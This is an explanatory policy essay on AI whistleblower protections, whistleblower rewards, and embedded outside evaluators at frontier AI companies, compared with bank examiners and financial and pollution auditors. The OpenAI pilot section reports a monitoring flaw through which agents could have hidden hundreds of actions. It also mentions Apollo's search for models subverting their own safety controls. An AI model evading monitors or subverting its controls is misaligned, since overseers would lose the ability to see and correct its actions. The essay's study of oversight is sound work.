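When a company's culture and rules fail, the public may have to depend on an employee who will risk her job to report a danger. Governments can lower that risk by protecting her and perhaps paying her. Outsiders can also go into the company and see the test results themselves, so that no employee has to take that risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) named whistleblower protection and outside evaluation among the main ways to make AI companies more transparent.

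### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, a few weeks after the dispute over OpenAI's exit papers, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law focuses on illegal activity, while no law yet covered many of the dangers they feared. For example, a researcher who thinks a model is too good at helping people make poison may find that the company has broken no rule. The signatories also said that confidentiality agreements stopped them from taking their concerns to anyone except the company that might be ignoring them.

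They asked AI companies to commit to four things:

- Never ban criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
- Give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
- Let staff raise concerns openly, including in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- Never retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

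Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

Publishing confidential information is the hardest of these for a company to accept, because anyone who leaks a secret could claim that the proper channels had failed. The signatories agreed that staff should try an anonymous process first, once an adequate one exists. But a company and its critics will disagree about what is adequate. If the promise is voluntary, the company decides, while a law can give that decision to a court.

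### What the law protects

California's SB 53 has protected some AI staff since January 2026. In the European Union, the AI Act extends the bloc's general whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The US Congress has not yet passed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

| | California's SB 53 | EU directive and AI Act | US bill (pending) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former workers, contractors, job applicants and shareholders, among others | Current and former employees and contractors |
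| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's frontier AI rules | Actual or likely breaches of the AI Act | Security lapses, breaches of federal law on AI, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
| Whom they can tell | The attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or colleagues with power to investigate | The company or the authorities, and the public in limited cases | Federal agencies, Congress or managers |
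| Remedy | Court orders against retaliation, and legal fees | Compensation under national law, with the burden of proof on the employer | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

California's law covers researchers who test models before release, but it probably wouldn't cover someone who works on pretraining, as Jacob Coxon did. Earlier drafts also covered contractors and unpaid advisers. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

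Calling whistleblower protection an "illusion" is a bit harsh. An older California law protects any employee who reports a breach of the law to the authorities, and SB 53 makes it illegal for the largest developers to break their own published safety policies. A pretraining engineer who reports such a breach therefore has some protection. He has much less if he warns about a danger that breaks no rule, which was the letter's complaint.

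SB 53 covers such warnings only from safety staff, and only if the danger is extreme. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) criticise the law's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The researcher might struggle to connect 12 successes in 100 attempts with harm on that scale. She could more easily report that the company is breaking its published limit of 10. She needs only reasonable cause to believe this, so the law would protect her even if her manager turned out to be right about the grader. But if the company first raised its limit to 15, she would have no breach to report.

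The anonymous internal channel that SB 53 requires is also too slow for her. The company only has to update her on its investigation once a month, and the launch is three weeks away. She could still be identified, because only a few people have seen the test results and her manager already knows which of them was worried.

The law would help her most if the company dismissed her. She would have to show that her report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for a legitimate reason. This high standard matters because a company can usually find another reason to dismiss an employee, as the dispute over OpenAI's three dismissals showed. She could also ask for a temporary court order while the case continues, which is valuable to someone whose shares vest in three months.

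### Europe and Washington

The European rules come closest to what the letter asked for on public disclosure. Whistleblowers who report a breach to the authorities can go public if the authorities take no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. Whistleblowers can go public immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the public is in imminent danger, or that the authorities would fail to protect them or deal with the breach.

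In principle, European law protects whistleblowers only when they report breaches of the law. But ignoring a danger can itself breach the AI Act's duty to assess and reduce serious risks, so a report of danger can qualify for protection without any change to whistleblower law. This protection is weaker for researchers outside Europe. A researcher in San Francisco can report to the European Commission's AI Office, which opened a channel for such reports in November 2025, but she would have trouble using a European court to get her job back in California.

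The American bill, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would give legal protection to anyone who reasonably believes that a company has failed to respond to a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal law has used this standard for government employees for decades, and that courts haven't required a catastrophe before someone may speak. They give the example of an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the attack on Hugging Face and warned the government. It is unclear whether current law would have protected him, since most private-sector protections cover only particular kinds of wrongdoing.

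The bill would also stop companies from using arbitration clauses to keep these disputes out of court. Staff would have six years to bring a claim, while federal employees generally have three, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November. In June, he and the Democratic senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which gives the protections a better chance of a vote. Negotiators were still working on the defence bill in late November, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). If neither version has passed when the new Congress convenes on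 3 January 2027 (Greenberg Traurig, *Defense Readout*, 2026), the sponsors will have to start again.

Neither California's law nor the federal bill lists outside evaluators among the people a whistleblower can tell. A researcher who showed METR a confidential test result without permission would therefore have little protection under either, although METR might understand the result much better than the attorney general's office. Lawmakers could fix this by adding licensed evaluators to the list.

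### Paying people to report

Protection from retaliation at best leaves a whistleblower no worse off. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also pays her between 10% and 30% of what the government collects if her information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. In 2023 the SEC paid one person $279 million.

The argument for rewards is that reporting hurts the whistleblower and mostly benefits other people. The evidence that money brings more cases to light is fairly good, and it goes beyond the high share of health-care frauds that employees exposed. In *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), Dey and colleagues studied court decisions that increased the financial incentives for reporting fraud against the government. They found that people then filed more cases, the government joined a larger share of them, and companies settled a larger share. If the money had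 mainly attracted worthless claims, those shares should have fallen.

However, giving whistleblowers a share of the penalty does little for AI safety unless the law sets a large penalty. If a researcher would receive 20% of any penalty and there is a 10% chance that her report leads to the maximum, California's maximum of $1 million would give her an expected reward of $20,000. Under the SEC's rules she would get nothing, because awards require a penalty of more than $1 million. If she thinks there is a 20% chance of dismissal before her vesting cliff, reporting costs her $166,000 on average, and the maximum penalty would have to be at least $8.3 million to offset this. The European maximum of about $2 billion for Anthropic would make the expected reward $40 million, but the EU doesn't pay whistleblowers. She would also get no reward if the company had broken no law.

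Legal 500 notes that the federal AI bill contains no rewards for whistleblowers. Staff at AI companies can sometimes use the SEC's whistleblower programme, but only if the company has broken securities law. If a company told investors that a model had stayed within its safety limit when a researcher's results showed otherwise, the researcher might have a case. A company that gave investors no details about the limit would be harder to accuse.

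Rewards also have drawbacks. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year, more than half of them from two people, and paid 47 whistleblowers. An AI regulator that received tips on that scale would need enough experts to find the few serious warnings. A reward that grows with the penalty might also tempt someone to wait while the harm gets worse, though the SEC can pay less to people who delay unreasonably. Colleagues may share less with a researcher who could earn millions by reporting them, which would seriously harm a safety team's work. Some people also speak out without being paid, as most of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample did.

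Compensating whistleblowers for what they lose would avoid some of these problems. A public fund could promise to replace the researcher's $830,000 if the company dismissed her for making a reasonable report. She would gain nothing by exaggerating or waiting. At a 20% chance of dismissal, the fund would pay an average of $166,000 per report. It could pay even when the danger she reported broke no law. Someone would still have to decide which reports were reasonable and which dismissals were retaliation, but courts already decide similar questions.

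### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators make the public less dependent on employees to report problems. An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee. Finding problems is the evaluator's job, so they don't have to risk their career to report one.

Until recently, evaluators had much less access. METR tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023 but seemed to have had no special access after that, according to *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a 2024 post from the blog AI Lab Watch. A statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* described METR's early work with companies as "informal" and said it had no formal access commitments. As late as January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues wrote that evaluators often got limited access, limited information and little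 time. The EU's code of practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means.

Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced on 15 October 2026, goes much further. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing what it removed, as Reuters reported.

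METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Anthropic plans two lower tiers, and evaluators in the lowest need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. The researcher's dangerous task could easily be biological, and the specialists best able to judge her results would then need the company's permission to publish their view.

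Six people are also very few for a company of 5,300. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and would spend most of their time just keeping up. His industry sells security reviews, but simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose the evaluators have time to examine a quarter of the important test results, recognise 80% of the dangerous ones, and report 95% of those. They would raise the alarm in 19% of dangerous cases, barely above the 16.8% in the researcher's example. If they could examine every result, the figure would be 76%, but if managers still acted on only one warning in five, the warnings would change only about 15% of the decisions.

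METR published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November, according to its list of updates. Reviews that take this long are useful for judging the company, but they come much too late to help with a launch three weeks away. METR's six embedded staff may be able to work faster.

### OpenAI's pilots

OpenAI tried a smaller arrangement between 21 July and 11 August 2026. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. The two researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and the devices it lent them never left the building.

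Two outside evaluators found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system in three weeks, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions (The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*). OpenAI said it had since fixed the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this. OpenAI's much larger staff had apparently missed these weaknesses, which is good evidence that giving outsiders access is worthwhile.

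The public learned much less than OpenAI did. The company received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary and let OpenAI redact sensitive information. According to The Wall Street Journal, METR said that OpenAI redacted some findings. Under the terms, the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what the company had removed.

After the 2026 pilot, readers knew only that something was missing. METR had been able to say more in 2025, when it evaluated GPT-5. Its employee Lucas Sato listed what METR had left out, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none of it affected the conclusions, so readers could judge how much the omissions mattered.

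OpenAI had reason to be cautious, because a detailed description of a flaw in its monitoring could help an attacker or even another model. But that reason no longer applies once the company has fixed the flaw. The evaluators could check the fix and publish the finding a few weeks later.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert their own safety controls. Apollo says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests. Both arrangements are more open than the summer pilot, but Apollo's access is "scoped" (limited to agreed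 areas). Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access.

### Who pays, who chooses and who can end it

Anthropic has compared its arrangement with the examiners that regulators place permanently inside large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison shows how much power AI evaluators lack:

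| | METR at Anthropic | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Examiners at US national banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | METR takes no payment from the company, which supplies access and equipment | METR took no payment; OpenAI supplied access and equipment | The banks, through compulsory fees |
| Who chooses the evaluator? | Anthropic | OpenAI | The regulator |
| What can they see? | Most internal systems, but not model architecture | The monitoring system and related code and documents | Nearly all the bank's records |
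| What can they publish? | Their findings, with narrow redactions they can dispute | A broad summary that OpenAI could redact | Very little |
| Who can end the access? | Anthropic, since no law requires it | It ended after three weeks | Only the government |
| Can anyone order a fix? | No | No | Yes, the regulator |

Bank examiners publish almost nothing, but their agency can order a bank to change what it does. METR has no such power over Anthropic, though it can publish a great deal. Publishing can partly make up for this, because customers, politicians and staff may react to a bad report. It works less well when the problem is something the evaluators can't see.

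Model architecture is the most important example, as the dispute at OpenAI over harder-to-monitor designs showed. Anthropic's fear of leaks is understandable. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and probed its systems, though METR believed they had obtained no sensitive information. But OpenAI's summer pilot suggests a compromise. Anthropic could let one or two evaluators study the architecture on devices that never leave the building and report only whether the design makes the model harder to monitor.

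Banks pay for their examiners, while METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. The examiners are still more independent in the ways that matter, because a bank can't dismiss them for a harsh report. METR doesn't need companies' money, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. But it can't study unreleased models without access, which companies provide along with tokens, the credits it uses to run their models. A company that disliked METR's findings could give that access to another evaluator next time.

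Evaluators also have to be independent of the developer, for example by not owning its shares or taking its funding, as Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports. Financial independence removes the incentive that is easiest to measure, but not the influence of friendships or the hope of a job. The field is small, and people often move between companies and evaluators, as Joe Benton did when he left Anthropic for METR.

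### When the audited firm picks the auditor

Companies have long chosen and paid their own financial auditors, with mixed results. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the following year in an accounting scandal. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made independent directors responsible for hiring auditors, banned auditors from selling many other services to the same client, and set up a body to inspect their work. But clients still pay their auditors, and the experiments by Moore and colleagues suggest that even imagining a company as a client makes an auditor slightly more lenient.

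Better evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described the results in "Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms" (2013). Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air. The researchers had others repeat the measurements and found that 59% did.

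For a random half of the plants, Duflo and colleagues then assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and rechecked some of their readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. These auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether choice, pay or rechecking mattered most. Judging whether an AI model is dangerous is also much harder than measuring smoke, which should make outside checks more difficult but also gives a friendly evaluator more room to interpret results generously. Auditors were willing to misreport a number that anyone could measure again, so AI companies shouldn't expect outsiders to trust a judgement that nobody can check.

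### Audits required by law

So far, AI companies have given outside evaluators access voluntarily. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028, so a company covered by its law won't be able to end outside scrutiny just because it dislikes a report. But a law that lets the company pick and replace its auditor would repeat the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Federal law could also override the requirement before it takes effect, as Anthropic's leaked draft would have done.

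Representative Lori Trahan published a stronger proposal, a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act, on 19 November. As Kasanmascheff describes it, developers that had spent at least $5 billion on AI in the previous three years would face continuing assessments by on-site assessors with access to internal models and staff. Developers would choose the assessors at first, subject to independence rules, and the Commerce Department would start assigning them once enough were licensed for a given type of risk. If a company failed to fix a problem the assessors found, the department could hold a hearing and then order it to act.

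This would do better on most of the table's questions than any arrangement in use today. Letting companies choose their assessors at first is a reasonable concession, because few people can do the work, but that stage could last a long time if the department were slow to license assessors. A fixed end date would help. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Trahan's Republican co-author hadn't agreed to the new version, and she may go ahead without him.

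An assessor assigned to work on-site would also give the researcher another option. She could show her results to the assessor, whose job would be to read them, and her manager couldn't call it a leak. For this to work, the law would have to let every employee speak privately with the assessor, and the company would have to lose more by punishing an employee for doing so than it could gain by launching earlier.
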